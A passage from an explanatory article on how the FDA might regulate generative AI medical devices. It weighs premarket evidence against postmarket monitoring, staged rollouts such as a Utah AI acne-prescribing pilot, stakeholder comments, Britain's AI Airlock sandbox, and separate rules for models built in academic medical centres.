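Lenz points out that FDA's guidance on benefits and risks in PMA and De Novo reviews already allows such a trade, with postmarket data filling gaps when questions about effectiveness remain. In Lenz's experience, the agency has been reluctant to use this option. If FDA used it for generative devices, Lenz expects that it might extend the approach to other devices.

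Some failures are too rare, or too dependent on local conditions, for any affordable study to find before sale, and patients go without a useful device while it waits for approval. These arguments for the trade are more convincing when the doubt is about how much a device helps than about how badly it might hurt someone. For example, a chatbot that saves nurses less time than expected can be withdrawn with little harm done.

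The main objection is that monitoring finds harm only after patients have suffered it. Suppose a chatbot was expected to give dangerous advice in 0.1% of conversations, but the true figure is 0.5%. It handles 10,000 conversations a week, and clinicians review a random 200. The manufacturer investigates if the reviewers find at least four dangerous replies in four weeks, a rule that would give a false alarm less than 1% of the time. At the true rate, the rule has only about a 57% chance of triggering an investigation in the first four weeks. By then, about 200 patients have received dangerous advice.

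### Does FDA have the power?

The trade would depend on FDA's power to make manufacturers do the monitoring. FDA states that its paper doesn't address whether the approaches fall within its existing legal authority. Lenz thinks the postmarket proposals may need new powers, while those for premarket review seem to fit existing ones. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers have broader doubts about FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

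Section 522 covers only some devices. Paragon Health Institute notes that FDA has called its authority under the section limited and acknowledged that it can't afford to expand such surveillance much. The institute proposes that hospitals, manufacturers and makers of health record systems voluntarily do most of the surveillance through a shared registry of results, and only for devices that are both unpredictable and capable of real harm. Manufacturers would take part to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. That may be enough for a company whose product works well, but companies have less reason to join the more they have to hide.

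Lee and colleagues suggest a stronger incentive, a clearance that lapses unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. A manufacturer that neglected its monitoring would then lose the right to sell the device, and FDA wouldn't have to prove harm. Ordinary 510(k) clearances don't expire, so this would probably need a change in the law.

### What the comments ask for

FDA received widely varied advice in the 500 or more comments on the paper, according to RAPS. The AMA, which represents American doctors, called for oversight based on risk. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be accountable for safety and performance. Under that view, a hospital shouldn't become responsible for finding failures that FDA agreed to leave unresolved.

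The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants controls after sale to be proportionate to a device's risk. It dislikes the idea of certifying a device's general "competency". It would rather have manufacturers test devices on specific tasks, then state where each device is reliable, where it isn't and what remains uncertain. Such a statement would be useful because FDA can't decide what to monitor until someone has written down what is unknown.

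An earlier FDA consultation, on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, drew more direct answers about monitoring. Healthcare Dive reported that it received over 100 comments. Patients asked for stronger reporting after devices are sold. Medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for this reporting. Device companies wanted FDA to use its existing rules and opposed universal new requirements.

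The American Hospital Association took a middle position in that consultation. It asked for closer monitoring of higher-risk devices and for adverse event reports that can capture problems such as model drift, according to 24x7, a magazine for people who manage hospital equipment. It also suggested that a detailed monitoring plan, with extra controls where appropriate, could speed up clearance. FDA is now considering a similar arrangement. But the association warned, as a member of FDA's advisory committee had in 2024, that small and rural hospitals may lack the resources to monitor devices this way.

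Patients and companies disagree mostly about who bears the consequences of uncertainty. A company gains from earlier sale, while the patients who use the device first take the added risk. If FDA accepts less evidence before sale, it seems fair to require the company to pay for monitoring and to tell those patients that the evidence is incomplete.

### Releasing a device in stages

Limiting how many people use a device at first can greatly reduce the harm it does before monitoring finds a problem. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example starts with only 200 conversations a week, and a clinician approves every reply before the patient sees it. The clinicians review the same number of conversations as before, so they are just as likely to discover the problem within four weeks. But the chatbot produces about four dangerous replies in that time instead of 200, and a clinician has the chance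 to stop each one.

Utah is trying a version of this. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it, and after that a physician checks a weekly sample.

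By the rule of three, 100 patients without a serious error would rule out error rates above about 3%, and 500 would rule out rates above about 0.6%. These limits are reasonable for acne creams, which seldom do lasting damage, but would be far too high for insulin, where an error rate of 0.6% could put many patients in hospital.

A stage that ends after a set number of patients could end too soon, because a popular service might treat 100 people within days, before a slow skin reaction had time to appear. Each stage should therefore also last a minimum time, and end only if the results meet a criterion set in advance.

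For the head CT software, a first stage might involve five hospitals. A second radiologist would read every unflagged scan within an hour, and the stage would end once the software had missed 60 bleeds. If the first radiologist had postponed no more than six of them, the software could go to more hospitals with fewer checks. This would take about six weeks and 4,900 extra readings. The result might be misleading, since radiologists who know that a colleague will check their unflagged scans may postpone more of them than usual, or may take extra care because their postponements are being counted.

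US device law doesn't fit this plan well. FDA can restrict a device's distribution as a condition of PMA approval, but a 510(k) clearance normally lets the manufacturer sell to the whole market at once. The manufacturer could run the first stage as a clinical study before clearance, which would give FDA the results in time for its decision. In later stages, the manufacturer would have to limit distribution voluntarily.

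Britain's MHRA launched the AI Airlock in 2024 to work on problems of evidence before products go on general sale. It is a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies with a few selected products work with the regulator, approved bodies and the National Health Service. They try out ways to answer a particular question, such as how to detect false content in AI-written text or how to monitor a model in use. Taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale. A regulator can therefore learn from the Airlock what to ask for without exposing many patients to an unproven device, but can't learn how the device will perform across hundreds of ordinary hospitals. In October 2026, US and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

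### Models built inside academic medical centres

Teaching hospitals build some models for their own patients rather than for general sale. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, argues in JAMA Health Forum that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these models should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

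There is a good case for treating these models differently. The builders work in the same institution as the clinicians who use the model, so they can watch how people respond to it, compare its outputs with later diagnoses and switch it off the same day. They also know which scanners it will be used with. A commercial manufacturer has to persuade a reviewer that its software will work at hospitals the manufacturer has never visited.

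But a hospital that builds its own model also judges its own work. Its researchers may be reluctant to report that a project they have spent years on is missing bleeds, and one centre may have too few cases to notice a rare failure. Separate rules would need to require some outside check on the results and set a clear limit on where the centre may use the model. If the centre gave the model to a rural partner hospital with different scanners and no data scientists, most of the reasons for lighter review would no longer apply, and the partner's patients would need the same protection as if the model were a commercial product.
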